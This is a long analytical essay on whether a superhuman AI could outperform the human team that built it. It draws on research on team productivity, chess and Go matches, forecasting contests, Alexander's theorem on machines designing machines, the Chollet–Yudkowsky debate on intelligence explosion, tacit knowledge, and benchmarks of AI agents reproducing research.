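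Specialisation makes the error worse. Building a large AI model takes expertise in fields such as chips, networks, data, training methods and testing, and no single researcher has mastered them all. If a project needs ten specialties and each person has one, a lone researcher would have to learn nine more before she could finish. The first nine colleagues therefore make the project possible, even though the thousandth may add almost nothing. Both errors lead the formula to understate what a team is worth compared with one ordinary person, so the figures of 8, 32 and 178 may all be too low.

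### Why a faster mind avoids the penalty

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and λ is 0.5, so together they produce 10 times as much as one researcher working alone. To multiply its output by ten, the company could hire another 9,900 people, since 10,000^0.5 is 100. If it had a way to make the original 100 think and work ten times as fast, that would also multiply output by ten, because they would do ten years of work each calendar year. In general, multiplying the headcount by s multiplies output by s^λ, while multiplying everyone's speed by s multiplies output by s.

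A single fast mind does even better than a small fast team. It knows what it has already tried, needs no meetings, and can begin each step as soon as the last is finished. On the project where 5 per cent of the work must be done in sequence, a mind that works 20 times as fast as a person beats a thousand people, and one that works 1,000 times as fast beats any number of them. This assumes its experiments also run faster, which they may not.

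Some models of AI progress do not distinguish between one fast mind and many copies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds the work of AI and human researchers, combines the total with computing power for experiments, and raises the result to the power λ. If we ignore the experiments and set λ at 0.5, a machine that does the work of 100 people counts as 10 lone researchers. This is reasonable if the machine is 100 copies that may get in each other's way, but one mind that works 100 times as fast as a person should count as 100.

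### Small groups in the laboratory

Psychologists have compared groups with their best members, though on much smaller problems. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked people to work out a rule from evidence, either alone or in groups of four. They then compared each group with the best, second-best, third-best and worst of four people who had worked alone. The groups did as well as the best individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as well as the second-best at finding correct ones, so the best of four people would have done worse at finding correct rules by joining a group.

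Patrick Laughlin later led a study in which groups did better. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), ten letters stood for ten numbers and the solvers had to work out which was which. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters and learned the answer, also in letters. If A stands for 3, B for 5 and H for 8, the answer to A + B is H. They then guessed at part of the code and learned whether they were right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and the groups proposed more complex sums.

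So someone who only just beat the best of three solo solvers could still lose to a group of three. But groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. If λ can be meaningfully calculated between three people and five, it would be about zero.

The code-breaking problem suits groups because its feedback is quick and certain, so when someone has a good idea, the others can see that it is good. An AI researcher with a good idea may need months and a lot of computing power to convince her colleagues, and in the meantime they may outvote her. Fund management has the same difficulty, and teams seem to gain little there. Prather and Middleton in 2002 and Chen and colleagues in 2004 found that team-run mutual funds did no better than those run by individuals, and sometimes did worse.

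For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them a range of tasks, such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and making collective moral judgments. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. In the first of the two studies, a single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups. It correlated only weakly with the members' own intelligence, at 0.15 for their average and 0.19 for the cleverest member (1 would be a perfect correlation). Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared the talking more evenly.

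If those correlations are right, we learn very little about a team by testing its cleverest member. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data that year and found little support for a single general factor of collective intelligence. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded in 2021 with a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supported the general factor and found that how a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' individual skill did.

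This dispute is about why one group beats another, whereas the argument about superhuman intellects depends on how much a group beats one person. The correlations in Woolley's experiments could be the same whether all the groups were ten times as good as their best members or half as good. The members also spent a few hours together at most, while a research team has years to learn who is good at what.

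### Teams in science and the burden of knowledge

For *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams were cited more than papers by single authors, and the advantage was growing. Near the end of the period, a team's paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least a thousand citations.

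In science and engineering, papers with two authors received 1.30 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. Even in the 1990s, two-author papers received fewer citations per author than solo papers. If citations measured output and every paper took its authors the same amount of time, the figures would imply a λ of 0.38 in the 1950s and 0.80 in the 1990s. Neither assumption is very safe, because authors work on several papers at once, and a promising or well-funded project may attract both more authors and more citations. Still, the rise in relative citations suggests that collaboration has become more valuable.

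Jones called his explanation the burden of knowledge. Like Sandberg, he argued that growing knowledge makes people specialise and work in larger groups, but he added that they may also have to study longer before they can contribute anything new. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he found all these changes among American inventors in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, they became less likely to switch fields, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose by about 17 per cent per decade. In a separate study, he found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

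If Jones is right, much of a modern team's advantage over one person comes from the limits of a human life. Nobody lives long enough to learn ten specialties to the frontier and still have time to use them. A superhuman intellect that surpasses every specialist in her own field must have mastered all ten. It doesn't need colleagues to fill gaps in its knowledge, and it can notice connections between fields that no two specialists would have discussed. The team can still work on many things at once, which a machine running alone cannot, and the formula N^λ describes that advantage fairly well.

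An augmented human is in a weaker position. An engineer with an implant might reason better than any of her colleagues but still know only her own field, so she wouldn't surpass the chip designer at designing chips. Unless the implant also lets her learn much faster, she would need her colleagues nearly as much as before.

### One player against many

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, choosing each move by vote. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move and the team had 36, including the time needed to check the votes. Four young players hired by the organisers recommended moves to the team, a group of Russian grandmasters published analysis, and volunteers ran chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He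 said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

He had some help, however. He sometimes consulted two other grandmasters, Yury Dokhoian and Boris Alterman, and he read the World Team's public discussion forum during the game. When someone asked him about this afterwards in an online chat, he replied, "Of course I used it to my advantage", and he thought he had needed an advantage. Reading the forum showed him many of his opponents' plans and let him use their analysis to check his own, so the game is poor evidence that one person could have beaten the team without its help.

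The World Team's organisation seems to have mattered more than its size. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. In 1999 the 15-year-old Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, collected suggestions and refutations from the forum into a single tree of analysis, which stopped people from duplicating each other's work. The voters took her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis proved that the position at that point was a draw with perfect play.

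On move 54 the voters followed Krush into a losing mistake, although another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have held the draw. On move 58 Krush's advice arrived late because of an email mix-up, and the voters chose the weaker of two moves by 49 per cent to 44, but the better one would have lost too. The team's failure to choose Bacrot's move resembles the result of Laughlin's 1991 experiment, in which groups found fewer correct rules than their best members would have.

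Chess also suits teams less than research does. The World Team had to agree on each move, and one mistake could lose the game, whereas a research team can try five ideas at once and keep the one that works.

The result in Go was more lopsided. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, five leading Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, and lost even though they could discuss every move. AlphaGo also won all three of its games that week against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. Some months earlier, a version of it had won all 60 games it played online against strong professionals. Against a program that beats the best individuals so consistently, four teammates would have to improve a player's game enormously to change the result.

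The version of AlphaGo that beat five professionals playing as a team in 2017 was probably not the first superhuman Go program. An earlier version had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016, but it never played a team. The 2017 game shows that a machine far enough ahead of each player can beat several of them together, but not that a machine which had only just overtaken the best player could do so. The five professionals also hadn't built AlphaGo. Its builders had made a program that played Go far better than they did but had no ability to design another one.

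### Ten forecasters against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between teams of people and teams of AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of b/h, where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what happened. If the human team gave it 50 per cent and the bot team gave it 41 per cent, the bots would score about −20.

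That was roughly their average in the second quarter of 2025. It was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, which is like giving 49.87 per cent when the humans gave 50. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935, meaning that gaps at least this large would occur about 93 per cent of the time if the two teams were equally good). *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a similar result for AI systems compared with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction.

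In the individual rankings, however, Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and that professionals took six of the top ten places. So the bots matched the professionals as a team, even though each bot was still behind the best professionals. Anyone who waited for a single bot to outperform every human forecaster before comparing the teams would have missed that the bots had caught up as a team.

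Pooling helped the bots only up to a point. Against the human team in the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, the team of ten scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Most of the 264 extra bots were presumably worse forecasters than the first ten, and their errors made the team's forecast less accurate. The formula N^λ can't describe this decline because it assumes that researchers are equally able and that output never falls as the team grows.

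Forecasting tests judgment, which research also needs. A researcher who can predict which experiments will work wastes less computing power. But the teams in these contests did very little of what research teams do. Metaculus combined forecasts on a yes-or-no question by taking the median. Nobody divided a question into parts or built on a colleague's result over several months, although in the spring contest the professionals could see each other's forecasts and comment on them. They also had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. The tie shows that AI systems can match a panel of experts at making separate judgments, but it is much weaker evidence that they could match a laboratory.

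### Alexander's theorem

In all this evidence, a team's advantage is a matter of degree. Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that a lone designer faces an absolute limit that a group might escape. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he proved that under certain assumptions a machine working alone can create only machines less intelligent than itself.

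Alexander measured intelligence by the size of the infinite numbers a machine can name. Mathematicians extend counting past the whole numbers with ordinals. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on without end. Alexander used computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. A program that prints that program names 1. A program that runs forever, printing names for all the whole numbers, names ω. In general, if every output of a program is a name, the program names the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals its outputs name.

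Now imagine shutting a machine in an empty room and telling it to spend eternity listing all the names it knows to be valid. Its level of intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than everything on its list. Suppose that machine X creates machine Y, knows Y's code, and knows that Y is truthful, in the sense that everything Y claims to know is true. The proof is short:

1. X uses Y's code to write a program, P, that prints every name Y would ever list.
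2. Because X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything P prints is a valid name.
3. So X knows that P is a valid name too. It names the smallest ordinal larger than everything on Y's list, which is Y's level.
4. X's level is larger than any ordinal X can name, so it is higher than Y's.

X can know all of this without running Y or P. A line of machines, each of which creates the next in this way, therefore gets less intelligent at every step. The line must end, because a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion" of advanced AI.

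The proof doesn't apply to two machines that each write half of Y's code and keep their half secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither knows its whole code. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compared this with the biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce for ever without an occasional second parent. He also found that if a single machine created both collaborators, and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, then Y must rank below that machine. This might restrict a team made of copies of one model.

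The theorem is not a reason to expect the building team to outperform its machine. Collaborators escape its limit only because neither knows what the other wrote, and the proof does not show that they would then succeed. A team whose engineers could all read the entire code would lose this exemption, even though sharing code usually makes engineers more productive. The theorem also ignores time, since it assumes that machines know everything that follows logically from what they know, however long the deduction would take. Alexander accepts that Y might be faster than X and better at solving problems, which are most of the abilities people would want in a successor.

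Alexander also considers the objection that Y could learn from the world after its creation, and so come to know things that X did not. He replies that we could tell X what Y has observed before comparing them. But X would then have the benefit of Y's experience, and the comparison would no longer show whether Y now knows more than X did when it built Y. Another objection is that naming ordinals has little to do with intelligence. He replies that it takes creativity and an ability to generalise, and that readers who doubt the connection may call the measure something else. A different name would not affect the result about endless lines of machines.

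The assumption that X knows Y to be truthful matters most, because without it a lone designer can build something more intelligent than itself. Alexander points out that a truthful machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself but cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would also know that it was truthful itself, which a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out for such a machine. Suppose that X prints such a copy and adds two things to the copy's knowledge: X's code, and the statement that X is truthful. The result, Y, is also truthful, because the added statement is true. Since Y knows X's code and knows that X is truthful, Y is more intelligent than X by Alexander's theorem. X did not have to know that Y was truthful to build it, just as engineers at AI companies build models without knowing that they are truthful.

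## How far an intellect depends on knowledge others supply

The comparisons so far have mostly included only people who work on a problem at the same time. But engineers also rely on earlier inventions, such as calculus, the transistor and the programming languages they write in. Several writers think this earlier work matters so much that no single mind, however clever, could design a mind superior to itself. If they are right, a machine that surpassed every individual person would be hardly any closer to outperforming the team that built it.

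### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a widely used software library for machine learning, made the case in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Billions of people have lived, and none of them has designed an intelligence greater than their own.
2. So a single human brain cannot do it alone within a lifetime.
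3. Civilisation as a whole may eventually do it, because most of our problem-solving ability lies in shared tools and records, such as books, computers and mathematics, and relatively little of it in our brains.
4. A superhuman AI will be one component of civilisation, as each of us is.
5. So a superhuman AI will be no more able to design its own superior than one of us is.

Chollet thought that civilisation would keep improving AI, with help from existing AI systems, at the roughly linear pace he believed science had kept until then. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's suggestion that a scientist's own thinking may matter little more to the whole process than "the work of a single transistor on a chip".

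Crivello objects that line 2 doesn't follow from line 1, because every achievement was unprecedented until someone managed it. The billions of lives are also weak evidence, because most people who ever lived died before electronic computers existed, and very few of the rest have tried to build an intelligent machine. Still, line 2 is probably true, since hardly anyone expects one person to work out chips, compilers and training methods from scratch.

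Line 5 is much harder to defend. Good assumed that a machine that outperforms each member of a team also outperforms the team. Chollet, by contrast, assumes that a job too big for any one of us is also too big for a single machine cleverer than any of us. Who is right about a given machine depends on how far it surpasses each person and how much the team gains by working together.

The argument also treats two kinds of isolation as the same. A woman stranded on an island has no colleagues or library, while a woman working late in an empty university building has no colleagues but still has the library, a computer and the internet. Chollet's remark that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape" is about someone like the islander, but an AI company's machine would be more like the woman in the university. In a fair replacement test, the machine gets the team's tools and records,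 so the team's only remaining advantages are its members' labour and whatever they know but have not recorded.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, asked why the reasoning in Chollet's essay doesn't also prove that humans can't achieve much more than chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it doesn't follow that no human can walk on the Moon. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence can't rise far above the human level. It is a much weaker answer to the claim about teams, because about 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and they drew on centuries of physics.

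Chollet had also argued that if brains were what mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that humans differ too little for us to learn anything from this. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. It probably had little new machinery either, because of the way sexual reproduction mixes genes. If some ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population had each part, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could seldom favour the full set. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal within a species, and we can't infer from the best human thinkers what a mind of a different design could do.

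However far machines may eventually go, the first superhuman intellect might be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest person. In that case, what clever people have managed alone is quite a good guide to what it could manage alone.

Chollet also cited feral children, who grow up outside human culture and never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that the visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light, yet nobody concludes that light contains the ability to see. There was no selection pressure for brains to develop without something that every child's surroundings supply. These cases therefore show that a human brain needs some input from other people, but not how much it needs or whether a machine would need the same.

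Yudkowsky thinks Chollet needs the premise that if civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get significantly further on its own. He calls this obviously false and gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, as a counterexample. The premise does fail as a general rule, so Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different from playing chess. He could say that chess takes one kind of work and gives a clear result within hours, while AI design takes many kinds of work and slow experiments.

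Yudkowsky then lists reasons why a machine might get more done than all of us. It could have a larger and faster brain, a direct link to its own computing tools and a talent for programming that humans never evolved. People share their thoughts through slow speech, and every newborn starts learning from nothing. He also cites Kasparov's win over the World Team, though Kasparov was reading the team's forum. These are good reasons to think some machine could outperform its makers, but a machine can be slightly cleverer than the cleverest person without being much larger, much faster or specialised in programming.

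Yudkowsky says he can't see what the word "individual" adds to Chollet's account of intelligence, since from outside it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred. That's fair if the worry is what the system will do. But the word matters a great deal for Good's inference, because if a hundred cooperating agents count as one intelligence, so does the team that built the machine.

In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, citing William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But Barak thought that a simulated population of average humans would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. On this view, a machine could be much less brilliant than its makers and still surpass them by doing a great deal of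 ordinary work.

### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's best evidence about inherited knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. People have accumulated knowledge of Go for more than two thousand years, and future professionals learn it as children from strong players. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned from records of human games, while AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves.

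AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. The program used those estimates to search through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The training software then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round of searches better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

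Yudkowsky asked why a more general program couldn't surpass the human understanding of how to reason or do science, if a program can surpass all human knowledge of Go this way.

A superhuman intellect might not need knowledge supplied by others, but AlphaGo Zero still needed experience, which it gained by playing 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program could play them so quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and every game ends with a clear winner. To learn AI design in the same way, a machine would have to train a model to test each idea, and training a large model can take months.

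AlphaGo Zero also depended on human knowledge outside Go. Its neural network, search method and chips came out of decades of computer science. It shows that a machine can surpass humans at a subject without human knowledge of that subject, but it did so in Go, not in the design of AI.

### Companies that improve themselves

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist and software engineer Ramez Naam argued that if Intel or Google built a smarter-than-human AI, it would not immediately be smarter than the whole set of people and computers that built it, or even come close. He put the number of minds behind it in the tens or hundreds of thousands, since he included everyone who had contributed to the hardware, to photolithography (the process that prints circuits onto chips) and to metallurgy.

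"Not immediately" is a reasonable answer for a machine that has only just overtaken the cleverest person. "Not even close" depends on counting metallurgists among the people the machine must replace, but the AI company and its machine can both buy the metallurgists' work as finished chips. The machine has to replace only the people at the company, who may number just a few hundred or a few thousand.

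Naam's larger claim was that superhuman intelligences already exist, in the form of organisations. His example, in a 2010 passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, is Intel. Its engineers use computers to design chips, the new chips make the computers faster, and the faster computers help to design the next chips. This loop helped to sustain Moore's law for decades, but it never led to runaway improvement. One likely reason is that better chips sped up only part of the work. The engineers' brains got no faster, and the more of the design work they did, the less a faster computer could help. A machine that did the engineers' thinking would speed up that part as well, so Intel's history is weak evidence about what would happen with such a machine.

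Naam also argued that a machine could outperform the team that built it without starting an intelligence explosion. Suppose a team with an intelligence of 1 builds a machine with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of designing a machine rises with the square of its intelligence. A designer twice as capable as the team can then build something only √2 times as intelligent as the team could. The machine's successor is therefore 41 per cent more intelligent than the machine, the next two gains are 19 and 9 per cent, and intelligence never exceeds 4. But Naam took the squared relationship from methods for simulating molecules and gave no evidence that it applies to designing minds. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, each machine would be twice as intelligent as the one before, without end.

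In March 2021 another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang, argued in The New Yorker that computers won't make themselves smarter. He used the example of a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. A good compiler produces fast programs. If you use it to compile its own code, you get a compiler that runs faster but still produces the same programs, so doing it again is pointless. To get a better compiler, somebody has to have a new idea. Chiang concluded that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of "human civilization as a whole", and de Vries mostly accepts this in *Until Its Time Comes*.

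The compiler example shows that a program doesn't get better just by working on itself. But a superhuman intellect, unlike a compiler, would have ideas, and they would be better than any of ours. Chiang still needs a reason to think that one mind's ideas would run out much sooner than civilisation's, and the compiler example doesn't provide one.

Even if improvement happens across civilisation rather than within a single mind, it need not be slow. Hanson pointed out in his commentary on Chalmers that civilisation's total capacity matters more than an isolated individual's, and that this capacity has grown at very different speeds. The human population doubled about every hundred thousand years when people foraged and about every thousand years when they farmed, while the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time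 to a few months or less. Machines and people together could therefore produce something very like an intelligence explosion before any machine could replace the people.

### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Anthropologists have looked at what clever people can do without inherited knowledge. They call the build-up of knowledge over generations, beyond what any one person could work out alone, "cumulative culture". *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) opens with 27 American frontiersmen who set off across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854, ignoring advice from the local Cuna. When their only fishhook broke, they couldn't make another that worked. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and they tried to signal with gunshots, which don't carry through forest as well as the low drums the Cuna used. Six men died, and a British survey party rescued the rest with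 the help of Cuna canoes and guides.

All 129 men on Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where, according to Boyd in *Culture*, the Central Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The men had a well-stocked library, according to Kay (2018) in *The Secret of Our Success*, but presumably none of the books explained how to live like the Inuit.

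In Australia, the explorers Burke, Wills and King lived on a fern called nardoo after watching the local Yandruwandha people eat it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* explains that each step makes the enzyme less harmful. The explorers skipped some of these steps and starved even though they ate their fill. Only King survived, because the Yandruwandha took him in.

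These stories show that intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge when time is short. They are weaker evidence about what a superhuman mind could work out eventually, because the explorers had only human intelligence. They were also hungry and ill, and had months at most to learn what the local people's ancestors had learned over centuries.

Henrich goes further and argues that individual brilliance has little to do with most technology. People often follow a useful procedure without knowing why it works. In parts of the Americas, cooks add wood ash to maize meal, which releases niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked the cooks about it, they said it was just their custom. Henrich also notes that inventors often arrive at the same breakthrough at about the same time, as with the telephone and calculus. Crivello had used Newton, who worked out much of calculus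 while avoiding the plague in the countryside, as an example of an individual pushing civilisation forward. But Leibniz invented calculus independently within about a decade, so civilisation would not have waited long for it without Newton.

In his lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) described how a society can lose knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the mainland thousands of years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had only about 24 kinds of tool and no longer fished or made warm clothing, while people across the strait had nearly all the same tools and hundreds more. He argues that learners copy imperfectly, and that a small population has too few experts to make up for the losses. In an experiment with Michael Muthukrishna, people learned a difficult image-editing task from either one or five members of the previous "generation".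 After ten generations, everyone who could learn from five people was more skilled than everyone who could learn from only one.

Other researchers dispute the effect of population size. Krist Vaesen and three colleagues found that the Tasmanian record itself doesn't fit the models, according to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016). Collard, Ruttle and colleagues did find richer toolkits in larger populations across 40 groups of farmers and herders, in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). But in a later summary, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, Collard counted more than two thirds of all tests against the hypothesis. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had people improve paper planes over several generations,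 and the smaller groups made the most progress.

This dispute affects how much a bigger team helps, but it doesn't settle whether one person could have invented the whole toolkit. *The elephant in the room* makes a criticism that matters more for a superhuman intellect, arguing that accounts of cumulative culture neglect people's ability to reason about how tools work. The more this reasoning contributed, the more a better reasoner could achieve without predecessors. If the rest was trial and error, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's book supposes, a machine could make up for missing predecessors by running its own trials wherever these are fast and need few resources, as AlphaGo Zero did.

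### Know-how that papers leave out

An AI system would be somewhat better placed than Franklin's crew, since much more of what its makers know is in writing, but some of it isn't. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that other physicists had already built and described in print. He described the case in *The TEA Set* (1974) and returned to it in a 1985 book. Nobody who relied on written sources alone got a laser to work. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had built one, and contact with a middleman who hadn't was no use. Even learners with a willing and experienced informant usually needed a long period of contact, and some failed anyway.

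Know-how that practitioners have but have not written down is called tacit knowledge. A later case took even longer to resolve. Russian physicists had measured how well sapphire keeps vibrating once something sets it ringing, which matters to people who build detectors for gravitational waves. Western laboratories needed about 20 years to repeat the measurement, and Collins (2001) attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. He sorted the reasons why a paper fails to pass on a skill:

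- Scientists keep some tricks to themselves, or have no room for them in the paper.
- They leave out details because they don't realise that the reader needs them.
- Some things are much easier to show than to describe.
- They do things that matter without noticing that they matter.
- They have skills that they can't put into words, just as most people can't state the grammar of their own language.

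A machine inside the company that built it could get around much of this. The company can give the machine access to its files, and the machine can ask the engineers about anything missing from them. AI researchers, unlike laser builders, do nearly all their work on computers, so logs may record important steps that an engineer takes without noticing. The machine might also learn skills that nobody can put into words by studying examples, as language models learned grammar without anyone stating the rules.

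In his 2010 book, which Taber reviewed, Collins argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, and that individuals draw on it by living among other people. He thought machines lacked this knowledge and so could not do things that depend on reading a social situation. Language models have since learned a good deal of it from what people write, but they have not learned a particular laboratory's practices this way if its members never wrote them down.

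### What a trained model inherits

No researcher could read as widely as a modern language model. The 19.9 million papers that Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi counted would take a person about 6,800 years to read at one an hour, eight hours a day. A model starts work knowing something about nearly every field, though it doesn't remember everything in its training data. A human team has to hire specialists to get the same range.

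The written record that a model learns from has gaps. Scientists publish successes much more often than failures, so a model that has read every paper may still propose an experiment that companies have already tried and abandoned. AI companies also keep many of their best methods secret. And a model's training data mostly predates its training, so the lessons the team learned while building it are missing from its weights. The team can provide those lessons later as documents, if anyone has written them down.

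*PaperBench*, a benchmark from OpenAI (Starace et al., 2025), gives some idea of how much written knowledge helps an AI agent. It tested whether agents could reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped write the marking scheme, which had 8,316 items. The best agent scored 21 per cent. On a few of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, against 27 per cent for the best AI system. So a published paper was not enough for the agents of the time to reproduce the work, and it wasn't enough for the people either, at least in two days.

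*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce improvements people had already made, with and without a description of them. The improvements came from a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Each record holder publishes the code and the next one builds on it, so the contest is a small example of cumulative culture. The agents received the code for one record and had to match the next. They achieved less than a fifth of the human speed-up on average without a description of what the next record holder had changed, while the best of them achieved somewhat under half with one.

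Both benchmarks used models that are now far out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what models could do by December 2026. But telling the agents what had worked at least doubled their progress, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the idea. Even with that help, the agents fell well short of the human result, which could mean that they lacked skill or that the descriptions left something out. An experiment modelled on Collins's would distinguish between these explanations by giving all the agents the paper but letting only some of them question its authors.

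The result of the replacement test also depends on when the machine questions its makers. Good expected people to teach the machine how they had built it before asking it to design anything. After a month of questioning them, it may have little left to ask, and it can then keep its own records of what works. If its makers leave on the first day, it has to rediscover whatever they forgot to mention, which could take a year even if it is a better designer than they are.

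### The augmented human

An augmented human would learn as other people do, by going to school and then working beside people who know more than she does. Unlike a machine that has only read about the work, she could visit another laboratory, watch someone build a laser and try it herself. In most other respects she would be worse off than the machine, because she would have one body and need sleep, and nobody could copy her. If her augmentation began before birth, she would be in her late twenties before she finished her training, though an adult with an implant could start sooner.

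Chollet doubted that extra intelligence would help much. According to Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that someone with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a large impact on their field than someone with an IQ of 130. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) found evidence against this in a long-running study of people whose test scores had put them in the top 1 per cent at about age 13. Those who scored higher within that group later produced more scientific publications and patents, even among people with the same degrees. So extra intelligence probably does help, but the study doesn't show whether it could enable one person to match a whole team.

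John von Neumann is about as good a test case as history offers for how far a brilliant person depends on others' knowledge. Outstanding mathematicians who worked with him thought he was quicker than any of them, and he made major contributions to quantum theory, game theory and the design of computers, but he did not build a computer alone. His 1945 report on how to design one drew on discussions with the team that built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and historians still argue over how much of the credit belongs to them. A group of engineers under Julian Bigelow took about six years to build his own machine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They had planned to use a new memory tube from the electronics company RCA, but it was late, so they used a method that Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn had developed in Manchester.

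Von Neumann didn't know how to make a reliable memory tube, though he may well have been worth ten good mathematicians. Being cleverer than the people in Manchester didn't give him what they had learned from making one. Likewise, an implant that made an engineer cleverer wouldn't supply what others had learned from practice. Vinding calls von Neumann a mathematical genius of the highest rank but denies that we can measure people's accomplishments on a single scale.

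Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by creating several embryos and choosing the one with the highest predicted IQ. They assumed that the predictions for one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is then 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a gain of 11.5 points, and the best of a thousand is 3.24 above, a gain of 24.3. Real predictions were much less accurate. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the methods then available would add about 2.5 points.

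Even the largest of these gains would not make anyone superhuman. If a couple's embryos would average an IQ of 130, which is already high, the best of a thousand would reach about 154. If IQs worldwide follow the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, more than a million living people score at least that high.

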